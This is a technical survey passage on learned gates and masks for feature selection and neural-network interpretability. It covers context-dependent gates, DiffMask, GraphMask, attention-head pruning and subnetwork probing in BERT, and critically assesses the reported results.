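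On a heart disease dataset with age and sex as context, weighted conditional gates reached 89.2 percent accuracy with an average of 6.5 features. Global gates that also received age and sex reached 87.9 percent with 18 features. The accuracies overlap, given standard deviations of about 2 points, but the conditional gates used far fewer features. They made cholesterol important for men from about age 50 and for women only after 70. Sristi and colleagues attribute the delay to the protective effect of estrogen before menopause, but menopause usually comes around 50, so estrogen is a poor explanation for a threshold at 70. They also proposed this explanation after seeing the gates, so it is a hypothesis to test on other patients.

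For house prices, with location as the context, weighted conditional gates explained 53 percent of the variance and kept about four features per location. Without the multipliers, conditional gates explained 40 percent, compared with 46 percent for a contextual version of the lasso. The multipliers matter because a feature's effect can reverse between locations, and a gate between 0 and 1 cannot change a feature's sign. For example, a nearby subway raised prices in the city centre and lowered them on the outskirts. Location also affects prices directly, so a mask that varies with location can itself carry information about the price to the predictor.

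The most specific comparison with outside knowledge comes from neuroscience. Levy and colleagues (2020) recorded 342 neurons in the motor cortex of mice that reached for food after a tone. They trained a separate classifier for each neuron in each of 23 time windows, 7,866 in total, to predict whether the mouse would get the food. The outcome became predictable two seconds after the tone, and 12 percent of the neurons signaled it with prolonged activity.

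Sristi and colleagues trained one model with time as the context. It too could predict the outcome from two seconds onward, and 12 percent of the neurons had weights above 0.25 in absolute value. The match in timing is meaningful because nothing in the method forces it. The matching percentage is weaker evidence because it depends on the cutoff, and the two analyses may have picked different neurons. Both analyses also use the same experiment, so their agreement cannot show that the finding holds in other mice.

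In a second experiment, the food was bitter, sweet or unflavoured, and flavour was the context. The correlation between gate values was 0.4 for sweet and bitter food, 0.7 for sweet and unflavoured food, and 0.6 for bitter and unflavoured food. Sristi and colleagues conclude that the brain encodes the outcome differently for each flavour. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how closely the gates for a single flavour correlate between two training runs. If that correlation is also about 0.6, most of the differences could be due to chance.

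### A separate mask for every example

In *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger compute a separate mask for each example from its input values. They motivate this with ten examples from two groups. In one group y = −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃, and in the other y = −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅. The data do not include group labels. A single mask for all examples would have to keep all five inputs, although only three matter for any one example.

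The gating network reads all the features of an example and outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each. Adding 0.5 to this number gives the mean of the feature's Gaussian gate. A second penalty discourages the network from giving similar patients very different masks. It is λ₂ times the squared difference between two examples' masks, weighted by how similar the examples are. The predictor can be a network or a linear formula. Even with the linear formula, the whole model is nonlinear because the formula uses different terms for different examples.

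The linear version was more accurate than the network version on all six datasets in the table, and on four of them it had the highest average accuracy of all 13 methods. On TOX-171 it reached 92.6 percent with a median of six features per example, while global gates reached 67.4 percent with 14 features. Yang and colleagues suggest that a linear predictor has less room to overfit.

The counts of six and 14 features are not directly comparable. With the global mask, a laboratory could stop measuring 5,734 features, while the per-input masks still require all 5,748. The network version reached 90.3 percent accuracy on TOX-171 with a median of one feature per example. One number rarely separates four classes so well, so the choice of feature may also convey information about the class, and accuracy alone cannot rule this out.

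Yang and colleagues also used the method to predict survival in SEER, a registry of breast cancer patients. It ranked patients better than other methods when the models kept few variables, and about equally well when they kept more than 28. For 57.2 percent of patients, the mask included age and tumour size, both of which doctors would expect to matter. For 1.2 percent, it kept only a ratio based on lymph nodes. The gating network took these patients' age as an input when it chose the mask, so age may still be relevant to their survival.

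### Gates without labels

Noise features do more damage when the data has no labels and the aim is to find groups. Suppose two clusters lie a distance r apart along one informative feature, and each noise feature adds a standard normal difference between any two examples. The squared distance between two examples is larger by r² on average if they come from different clusters than if they come from the same one, but d noise features give every squared distance a standard deviation of √(2d). For r = 3, the gap is 9. The standard deviation is 4 with 8 noise features and 40 with 800, so with 800 an example's nearest neighbours come from either cluster almost at random. The number of noise features at which the clusters can still be distinguished grows as r⁴.

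*Differentiable Unsupervised Feature Selection based on a Gated Laplacian* (Lindenbaum, Shaham and colleagues, 2020) uses gates to remove such features. It starts from the Laplacian score, an older method for ranking features without labels. This method links each example to similar ones and replaces each value of a feature with a weighted average over the linked examples. If L is the matrix that computes these averages and f lists the feature's values, centred and scaled to unit length, the score is fᵀLf. The score is high when linked examples have similar values.

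The older method computes the links from all the features, so noise corrupts them. Lindenbaum and colleagues compute L from the gated features instead and minimise

−(total score of the gated features)/m + λ Σⱼ P(zⱼ > 0),

where m is the number of examples in the batch. As the gates on noise features close, the links follow the real groups more closely. The informative features then score higher, which makes it easier to close the remaining noise gates. A second version needs no λ and maximises the average score per open gate.

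On the two half-circles with added noise features and only 100 examples, the version without λ kept exactly the two informative features at every number of noise features shown. On images of 3s and 8s with random backgrounds, the selected pixels lay mostly on the left side, where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. This match with the visible difference between the digits is meaningful because training used no labels.

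Lindenbaum and colleagues then used the selected features to cluster nine benchmark datasets and compared the clusters with the known classes. The gates gave the highest accuracy on six datasets and the second highest on three. On GISETTE, the gates reached 99.5 percent with 50 features, compared with 74.4 percent for all the features and 77.3 percent for the next best method. The gap was much smaller on every other dataset, so this result is worth checking independently. The accuracies are also best cases for every method, because the researchers used the labels to pick the best of six feature counts.

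An open gate here means instead that a feature follows the main groups in the data, whatever they are. If the strongest pattern in a set of tissue samples comes from the laboratory that processed them, the gates may keep the features that reveal the laboratory. Unlike in prediction, a second copy of an informative feature gets its own score, so its gate stays open whenever that score exceeds the penalty. The mask can therefore include many features that carry the same information.

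### Choosing which genes to measure

Biologists often want a short list of genes that identifies a type of cell, because measuring a few genes is cheaper than measuring thousands. Yamada and colleagues used the blood cell data from the nine-dataset comparison to train global gates to tell naive T cells from regulatory T cells, two kinds of immune cell. They trained on about 10 percent of the 20,742 cells, and 20 to 30 of the more than 11,000 genes were enough to classify the remaining cells.

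The test cells were new to the model, but they came from the same data collection as the training cells. A different instrument may detect some genes less reliably, so a laboratory would have to retest the list on its own measurements before relying on it.

Yang and colleagues compared per-input masks with genes that biologists already use as markers. The data contained two types of brain cell: microglia, marked by the gene ITGAM, and oligodendrocyte precursor cells, marked by PDGFRA. The linear version of their method predicted the cell type with 99 percent accuracy. Its masks almost always kept the right marker for each cell, with an F1 score of 0.995. Four other per-input methods had F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.50.

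The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because Yang and colleagues changed the second penalty for this test so that it rewarded different masks for dissimilar cells. Without that reward, a method does not need both genes, since one marker that is high in microglia and low in the other cells is enough to separate two types. A method that selected ITGAM for every cell would have an F1 score of 0.5, close to the scores of three of the four competing methods, and its mask could still be the sparsest one that predicts the cell type.

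## Masks learned for a language model that is already trained

A gating network trained with its predictor may leave out a useful marker gene because another gene identifies the cell type equally well. A sparse mask for a frozen language model can leave out a word for the same reason, even if the model used that word to reach its answer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduces DiffMask (differentiable masking), which is designed to avoid this mistake. DiffMask puts hard concrete gates on the tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and small classifiers set the gates based on the model's hidden states.

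### Erasure and hindsight bias

The most direct way to find out which tokens matter is erasure, which means removing a set of tokens and running the model again. If the output stays the same, the set counts as irrelevant. Removing the largest irrelevant set leaves a smallest sufficient set of tokens. A sentence of 25 words has about 34 million possible masks, so an exact search for this set is practical only for short texts. Removing one token at a time takes fewer model runs, but it misses tokens that can replace each other.

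De Cao and colleagues object to the result of the search as well as the computation it requires. Suppose a model reads a sequence of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. If the sequence has four 8s and two 1s, a single 8 produces the same answer, so the search keeps one 8 and discards the rest. But a model that is right about nearly every sequence must have counted all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. The search starts from the answer and finds a tiny input that reproduces it, but the model may have used the tokens that were dropped.

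The same thing happens with real text. In a passage about the Super Bowl, the Panthers stay at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practise at Stanford University and stay at the Santa Clara Marriott. The question is where the Broncos practised. Erasure keeps essentially only the answer, "Stanford University", and discards even the question. A model that receives only those two words has nothing else to choose, but with the full passage it needs the question to tell Stanford University from the hotels.

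### How DiffMask sets its gates

DiffMask trains its classifiers on a whole dataset and then uses them to predict masks for new texts, which De Cao and colleagues call amortization. One classifier works at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed the text, and there is another for each layer above. For token i, the classifier at layer k reads the token's embedding and its hidden state at that layer, and outputs a hard concrete gate vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ as its vote. The mask at depth ℓ is the product of the votes so far:

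zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × vᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × vᵢ⁽ℓ⁾.

A single vote of zero therefore removes the token. The model then runs again from the start on the masked text, with

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

in place of token i. The replacement value b is a learned vector, because a vector of zeros may carry information of its own. Models that predict text from left to right have no learned "absent" state at all, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, so zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them.

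The votes use a slightly modified hard concrete gate, stretched to the range −0.2 to 1.0, which can be exactly 0 but never exactly 1. Because the votes are multiplied together, the gates have to start almost fully open. At log α = 0, each vote would be above zero in 58 percent of draws, and all 13 votes for a 12-layer model would be above zero in fewer than one draw in a thousand. With the starting bias of 5, all 13 are above zero in roughly 94 percent of draws.

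Instead of fixing a price for each token, DiffMask limits how far the output may move. If y is the model's original output distribution and ŷ its output on the masked text, the problem is to

minimise the number of gates above zero, subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Training handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier ν. It adjusts the classifiers and b to lower

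expected number of open gates + ν(D(y, ŷ) − m),

and adjusts ν in the opposite direction. When the divergence exceeds m, ν rises and changes to the output cost more. When the divergence is below m, ν falls and more gates can close. At ν = 20, for example, keeping a token is worthwhile if dropping it would raise the divergence by more than 0.05.

De Cao and colleagues set fairly loose limits, with m at 0.5 for sentiment classification and 1 for question answering. If the original model is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.5 allows the probability of that answer to fall to 61 percent. Because one multiplier covers the whole dataset, training enforces the limit only on average, and individual texts can exceed it.

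After training, a token's score is the probability that its gate is active. A variant of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of inputs. At each layer, a classifier takes a hidden state as input, and its output determines whether a vector learned for that layer replaces the hidden state. Only the layers above then run again. This variant does not multiply votes across layers.

### Counting digits

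De Cao and colleagues first tested DiffMask on the digit-counting problem, where they could work out the right attribution. Each example has up to ten digits and a query that names two of them, such as 8 and 1. A feed-forward layer combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer reads the results in order. The model answered more than 99 percent of test examples correctly.

The feed-forward layer produced only two numbers per digit, so De Cao and colleagues could plot its output. The plot showed a clean separation between the digits named in the query and the others. The researchers concluded that this layer filters the digits and the recurrent layer counts those that remain. The correct attribution therefore gives equal weight to the hidden state of every queried digit and none to the rest.

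They measured each method's distance from this attribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For example, placing all the weight on one of three queried digits gives 0.32. DiffMask's average divergence was 0.00. Two methods that add noise to hidden states scored 0.18 and 0.24. Exact erasure scored 0.27, as did integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a blank input to the real one.

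The input masks also changed with depth in the expected way. At the embedding layer, where a digit's vector contains nothing about the query, DiffMask kept all the digits equally. One layer up, it kept only the queried digits.

However, this task suits DiffMask unusually well. Each hidden state depends only on its own digit and the query, so two 8s in the same sequence have identical hidden states. The classifier must give them the same score, so it can't keep one and drop the other. It also can't tell whether the 8s outnumber the 1s. In BERT, the language model in the other experiments, any hidden state above the embedding layer can contain information about the whole text, so the classifier has no similar restriction and could select a convenient few tokens.

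### Sentiment classification

De Cao and colleagues next tested whether hard concrete gates can solve the erasure problem itself. They turned off amortization and fitted separate gates to each sentence, using a small recurrent sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, on which they could also run the exact search. The gates found an optimal mask for 33 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. Their token-level F1 score against the exact solution was 81 percent, compared with 74 percent for REINFORCE.

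Hard concrete gates are therefore the better optimiser here, although they missed the optimum in two out of three sentences. The test does not measure faithfulness, because its target is the erasure solution, which De Cao and colleagues consider misleading.

They then applied the full method to a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment. The model's F1 score was 37.9 percent without masking, 38.3 percent with 46.3 percent of input tokens masked, and 38.9 percent with 67.6 percent of hidden states masked. These differences are too small to mean much on 1,101 validation sentences, so masking did no visible harm. But F1 measures agreement with the correct labels, and a model that is often wrong can change many of its predictions without changing its score. The limit on divergence is more direct evidence that the masked model behaves like the original.

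The masks depend little on the starting point. Across five random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1.

DiffMask dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation from the input, and kept adjectives and nouns. Words that human annotators rated strongly positive or negative stayed in the mask for more layers than neutral ones. De Cao and colleagues treat this agreement with human ratings as a sign that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. A model may rely on cues that no person would use, and a good method's explanations should then differ from the ratings.

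### Question answering, layer by layer

For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used a 24-layer BERT model and SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. On average, DiffMask dropped conjunctions at the embedding layer and prepositions at the first layer, but kept proper nouns until after layer 14 and punctuation until after layer 17. In the Super Bowl passage, DiffMask took 13 to 16 layers to drop "Santa Clara Marriott". It generally kept tokens in the question for more layers than tokens in the passage.

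The number of kept tokens cannot increase with depth, because a token that receives a vote of zero cannot return at a higher layer. This constraint partly explains the gradual narrowing in these plots, so the order in which tokens disappear is more informative.

Even in the upper layers, where DiffMask masked more than 95 percent of the tokens, the model kept its original answer in over 90 percent of cases. When that answer was wrong, the mask still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60 percent of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still one of the model's candidates. Alternatively, the classifiers may have learned to keep any name of the right type, such as a place for a "where" question. Comparing the 60 percent with how often the mask kept other names of the same type would help to distinguish these explanations.

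The hidden states followed a similar pattern. After layer 9, DiffMask could replace more than half of them, and the share it could replace rose steeply at layers 13 and 14, about where the hotel's name disappeared from the input mask.

### Separator tokens as inputs and as hidden states

BERT adds a classification token to the start of every text and a separator token to the end. It predicts sentiment from the top-layer state of the classification token. In the sentiment experiment, DiffMask dropped both tokens as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important.

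At the top layer, the classification token's state should get the highest score, because the prediction depends only on that state. DiffMask scored it highest in 99 percent of validation sentences, while a noise-based method by Schulz and colleagues did so in 71 percent.

The results for inputs and hidden states are compatible. A separator's input vector is the same in every text, so it carries no information about the sentence, and BERT can probably infer that the separator belongs there. Its hidden state varies because attention mixes in information from other tokens at each layer. De Cao and colleagues propose that the model uses the separator to collect information from the sentence. In question answering, the separator was also important as an input, since it marks where the question ends and the passage begins.

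But a state can be essential without storing anything about the text. In *What Layers When* (2025), learned gates in a Llama model with about a billion parameters had high values at the token that opens every text. Tokens in such a model can draw only on earlier tokens, so the first one cannot contain any information about the text that follows. The paper suggests that attention to this token keeps the other tokens from mixing too much.

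DiffMask's learned replacement vector does not rule out this explanation for BERT's separator. DiffMask replaces all the masked states in a layer with the same vector, so a vector that could replace the separator would also act as a separator at every other masked position.

Swapping states between texts is a better test of storage, because if a state stores information, swapping it should change the model's answer to match. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using three models fine-tuned to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They replaced the hidden state of the first full stop with the one from another prompt, then asked about a fact that only the other prompt contained. DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other prompt about 60 percent of the time when the swap was at layer 4, and about 20 percent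 at other layers. GPT-2's rate also peaked at layer 4, while the swap barely affected Gemma's answers.

Chauhan and colleagues also set hidden states to zero. The states of full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. So the storage explanation fits some models in some layers, and a result from BERT may not hold for a newer model.

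Other evidence comes from *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), which trained a copy of each model to rebuild the preceding text from one token's hidden states. This worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. Deleting punctuation from the input lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.0 to 41.9 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8 to 35.9 percent on BABILong, which scatters facts through a long text.

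Differences in method and task may explain why these losses occurred even though punctuation was dispensable as an input in DiffMask's sentiment experiment. Deleting a comma also removes a position where the model could store information, whereas DiffMask keeps the position and fills it with a replacement vector, so the layers above can still store information there. The tasks also differ, and punctuation did matter as an input in De Cao and colleagues' question-answering experiment.

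### GraphMask and the effect of amortization

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) applied the same approach to graph neural networks, in which nodes exchange messages along edges. Its method, GraphMask, puts a hard concrete gate on every message in every layer. A classifier sets each gate based on the message and the states of the two nodes, and a closed gate replaces the message with a learned vector.

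They also isolated the effect of amortization. In a version of the counting task, a network decides whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another, and the correct mask keeps every edge of both colours. The scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, separate gates for each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
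| GraphMask, shared classifier | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Both versions of GraphMask use the same type of gate and objective, so the shared classifier accounts for the improvement. Gates trained separately for each graph can keep one edge of the winning colour, or no edges when the answer is no, while a shared classifier has to use a rule that works across many graphs.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then analysed a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across documents. GraphMask kept 27 percent of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Agreement between five random seeds was fairly high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

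The shared classifier and the separate gates led to opposite conclusions about whether the bottom or top layer of this network matters more. With the shared classifier, 52 percent of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 20 percent in the top one. With separate gates, 0.4 percent were in the bottom layer and 91 percent in the top. To check, Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed whole layers of edges. Accuracy fell by 26 points without the bottom layer and by 7 without the top, consistent with the shared classifier's result. This test is better evidence than stability or unchanged accuracy because it does not use the gates, but it checks only the relative importance of layers, not the choice of individual edges.

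GraphMask kept some of the edges that link a name to a later reference, such as a pronoun, although an earlier test on the same network had found that these edges gave little benefit on average. Only 2.3 percent of the ones it kept also linked identical strings, compared with 32.4 percent in the whole dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network uses these links in harder cases, where matching strings is not enough.

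Another network, which labels who did what to whom in a sentence, already had a sigmoid gate on every message. Dropping the messages with unusually low gate values removed 42 percent of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1 points. GraphMask removed 96 percent of the messages from the network's best version and lowered F1 by 0.62 points. The network's own gates had learned to scale messages, so a low value did not mean that a message was unimportant. Part of the gap may come from GraphMask's learned replacement vectors, which help the network perform well when messages are missing.

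### What the model "knows" and what a classifier can decode

De Cao and colleagues claim that amortization produces better masks. They also say that if a classifier at layer 13 can predict that a hotel's name is dispensable, the model "knows" this at layer 13. But their classifiers are trained separately from the model, so a successful prediction shows only that the information can be decoded from the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

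DiffMask drops conjunctions at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything, so the classifier must have learned from thousands of examples that conjunctions rarely affect the answer. The same may be true of some decisions at higher layers. In a later paper, *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues themselves repeat the general criticism that classifiers trained on hidden states measure correlation and not what causes the model's predictions.

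DiffMask has one advantage over an ordinary classifier of this kind, because it removes the tokens and checks the output. But this check only confirms that the tokens are dispensable, which erasure would also show. The claim about what information the model encodes at a given layer still depends on the classifier.

Protection from hindsight bias also weakens in deeper layers. Early hidden states contain little about the final answer, so a classifier that reads them cannot tailor the mask to it. In the upper layers, the hidden states largely determine the answer, and a classifier could learn to keep just the tokens that support it. In the question-answering example, the most important tokens were eventually those in the question and the answer. This may be because the model had narrowed its options by then, or because the classifier inferred the answer from the hidden states and chose the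 mask to fit it.

The learned replacement vector can leak the answer as well. When De Cao and colleagues turned off amortization for BERT's hidden states, the replacement vector adapted to the single example being explained, and the gates closed on every state at every layer. A vector shared by a whole dataset cannot adapt to a single example, but the mask still depends on the content it hides. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) measured this dependence in a gated vision model for medical images. The model's design guarantees that hidden content cannot affect the prediction as long as the mask stays fixed. In a test on an earlier version of the model, the researchers replaced the hidden content with air in 213 images and recomputed the masks, and every closed gate reopened.

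A useful control for DiffMask would be to train the same classifiers on a different model's hidden states. If they predicted the dispensable tokens equally well, the information would be a property of the text and not of the model under study. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether a hint added to a multiple-choice question would change a model's answer. It found evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can. The explanations were faithful only after fine-tuning for this purpose, so they too depend on a skill learned through extra training.

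### Neurons that change a prediction

In the 2021 paper, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues looked, without any decoding, for a small set of neurons whose values can be changed to flip a language model's prediction. For example, if the subject of a sentence is "doctors", the aim might be to make the model prefer "admires" to "admire".

Here, a mask entry of 1 overwrites a neuron with a learned value, and an entry of 0 leaves it unchanged. This reverses the gates' usual role, so a sparse mask changes few neurons instead of keeping few. Training minimises the probability of the model's original choice divided by the probability of the alternative, with a limit on the number of overwritten neurons. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

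The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network, with 1,300 hidden units. Overwriting an average of 5 units at the subject of the sentence switched the verb between singular and plural in 88.8 percent of cases. For pronouns referring to someone identified by profession, overwriting an average of 5.7 units switched between "he" and "she" in 95.8 percent of cases. Overwriting units at every word needed an average of only 3.3 units and switched 99.3 percent of verbs, but disturbed the model's other predictions more.

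De Cao and colleagues also compared hard concrete gates with REINFORCE on the verb task. The gates took half an hour to flip 92.3 percent of verbs with 4.3 units. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to flip 87.6 percent with 6 units, or 5.2 hours to flip all of them with 20 units. On five newly trained copies of the language model, the gates again needed about 5 units and succeeded about 89 percent of the time.

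These results show that a few neurons can control the verb, which is close to the sense of "needed" in which removing a feature changes the output. They don't show that the model normally relies on those neurons, because the new values were trained to flip the prediction. Earlier work gives some evidence that it does, since other researchers set neurons to zero one at a time and identified units 776 and 988 as important for number. The gates selected unit 776 in all 25 runs but unit 988 in only 44 percent of them.

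### Masks in current language models

*VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) applied DiffMask to image patches, but recent work on language models mostly uses masks to locate concepts in hidden states. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include desiderata-based masking in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, and trace the technique to De Cao and colleagues, among others. It learns which parts of a hidden state to copy from one run of the model into another so that the output changes in a specified way.

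For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a mask selects the neurons that record the carry, copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. For Llama 3.1 8B, this kind of test succeeded 47 percent of the time on average across layers and 58 percent at the best layer. Tests on the answer to a multiple-choice science question succeeded 85 percent of the time on average and 100 percent at the best layer.

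A mask can only choose among the features it is given, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in the hidden state instead of selecting neurons, did better on the carry in Llama, scoring 54 percent on average and 65 percent at the best layer. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a long list of rarely active features, did not help. On the science questions in Gemma 2 2B, masks over these features averaged 70 percent for the answer, compared with 82 percent for masks over neurons.

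Later results suggest that better features are possible. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results in a public competition on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes hidden states by the local region they fall in and uses the same masking technique to select among its features. This method outperformed the other unsupervised methods and often matched supervised ones.

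Researchers also still train masks to steer a model's behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines whether a model can report the position where researchers injected a signal. It trains one mask to make the model more likely to name a position and another to make it answer that there is none.

Many of these newer masks don't use hard concrete gates. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue that such gates are hard to tune and unstable to train, and that each level of sparsity requires a new mask. In their comparison, training enough masks to draw a full curve across sparsity levels took about 50 times as much computation as their own method.

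Their method learns one score per component. At each training step it draws a random budget k and adds the same constant to every score, choosing the constant so that the sigmoids of the shifted scores sum to k. These sigmoids are the gate values, so the method needs neither noise nor an L0 penalty. The scores give a single ranking, so any component kept at a budget of 10 is also kept at a budget of 100. One training run therefore produces masks of every size, but the best single component may not belong to the best pair, so a ranking can miss the best mask at some sizes.

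Some recent work on prompt tokens, which DiffMask originally studied, uses no learned masks. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a fixed response twice, once with the full prompt and once with selected tokens replaced by an end-of-text token, and traces the difference in score back through the model's operations to individual tokens. It needs no trained classifier, so there is no uncertainty about what one has learned. But like erasure, it requires a response that is already known, and it measures the effect of removing tokens, not when the model stopped needing them.

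## Masks over attention heads, connections and other internal parts

Masks over tokens and hidden states show where a model holds the information it uses for a prediction. Researchers also put gates on the parts of a network that process this information. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each head or block takes as input the sum of the earlier ones' outputs, so every part connects to every later one.

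A gate can sit on an attention head, a neuron, a connection or a single weight, and researchers call the set of parts that a mask keeps a circuit. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is a common test case for this work, has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in the model, treating each head's three inputs as separate. With one gate per connection, the number of possible circuits has almost 9,800 digits.

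A circuit describes the original model only if the model's weights stay fixed while the gates train. The circuit also depends on what replaces a removed part, which may be zero, an average, a learned constant or the part's value on a different input.

Some studies score a circuit by comparing its output with the correct answers, and others by comparing it with the full model's output. Li and Janson prefer comparing it with the full model's output, because selecting a circuit for correct answers can remove parts that hurt the model's performance. The circuit may then outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

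### Pruning attention heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a hard concrete gate on each of the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence. The encoder had six layers with eight heads each. A closed gate set its head's output to zero. The researchers added the gates and an L0 penalty to a fully trained model, then continued training. They trained the encoder's weights along with the gates, but kept the weights of the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

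They measured the loss in translation quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. For English to Russian on WMT, a standard translation dataset, a model with ten heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model's 29.6. On film subtitles, a model with four of its 48 heads lost 0.25 BLEU. Nearly every gate ended up almost fully open or fully closed, so removing the noise afterwards made little difference.

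Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified three roles among the heads:

- Positional heads direct their strongest attention to the word just before or just after the current one at least 90 percent of the time.
- Syntactic heads link words that stand in a grammatical relation. In the WMT model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects found the right word 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for always choosing the most common relative position.
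- One head in the first layer points to rare words. In the subtitle model, it picked one of the two rarest words in 83 percent of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

With the subtitle model's encoder pruned to 17 heads, the remaining heads still covered all these roles. This is only moderate evidence that the roles matter most, because several heads in the full model shared a role, and a random choice of 17 might also cover many of the roles. There is stronger evidence from a separate attribution method that Voita and colleagues applied to the unpruned model, which also ranked the positional heads among the most important.

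As heads were removed, some of the remaining ones changed roles, and positional heads started to track grammar as well. The final mask therefore shows how few heads an encoder needs after adapting to the removal, not which heads the original encoder depended on.

Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the encoder and decoder. The subtitle model kept 28 heads and scored 32.27 BLEU, compared with 32.4 for the full model. A model with the same 28 heads trained from random weights scored 31.84, so heads that a trained model can do without may still help it learn. Training removed encoder heads first and mostly kept the heads that connect the decoder to the source sentence, which are necessary for translation.

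*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one explanation for why so many heads can be removed. It studies a simplified model of attention, removing heads greedily instead of with gates and rescaling the output of those that remain. The model needs only about one head per hidden feature in the data, so if it has H heads and the data has F features, about H − F heads can be removed. But real language has no agreed number of features, so we cannot use this rule to predict how many heads a translation model needs.

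*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Nam and colleagues, who trained gates to separate attention heads that help a prediction from heads that interfere with it. They found that a head's effect depended on context and on the other heads.

### Finding a subnetwork in BERT

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) kept BERT's weights fixed and used masks to test what the model had learned about language. The usual test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the model may have encoded the property, or the probe may have learned the task on its own.

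Cao and colleagues replaced this classifier with a simple output layer and a mask over BERT's own weights. They used hard concrete gates, usually one for each neuron, and set the removed weights to zero. The penalty coefficient λ stayed at zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then stayed at its maximum. This schedule allowed training to find a working subnetwork before the penalty forced it to be small.

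To see how much the probes learned by themselves, they repeated the test on BERT with random weights. In one version they randomised everything except the word embeddings, and in the other they randomised the embeddings too. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on both random ones. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random, embeddings kept | Fully random |
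|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | Classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical structure | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical structure | Classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | Classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The mask scored higher than the classifier on every task in the trained model. Its advantage on the random models, where a lower score is better, is less consistent than Cao and colleagues suggest. The mask scored much lower than the classifier for names in the fully random model, but slightly higher for part of speech in both random models. A mask and an output layer can evidently form a fairly good part-of-speech tagger from random weights, so finding a working subnetwork does not prove that the model learned the ability during training.

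Cao and colleagues also compared how much information each probe needs. A mask needs one bit per gate, while the classifier needs up to 32 bits per weight. With one gate for each of 72 large weight matrices (72 bits), the mask still scored well on part of speech and grammatical structure. The classifier's score fell steeply at about 20,000 bits. Both probes also had a trained output layer, which these counts exclude.

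The location of the surviving weights is better evidence about BERT. The weights for part of speech were in the lowest layers, those for grammatical structure were higher, and those for names were higher still. Earlier work that trained a classifier on each layer had found the same order. In the random model with its embeddings intact, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order comes from BERT's training rather than from the masking method.

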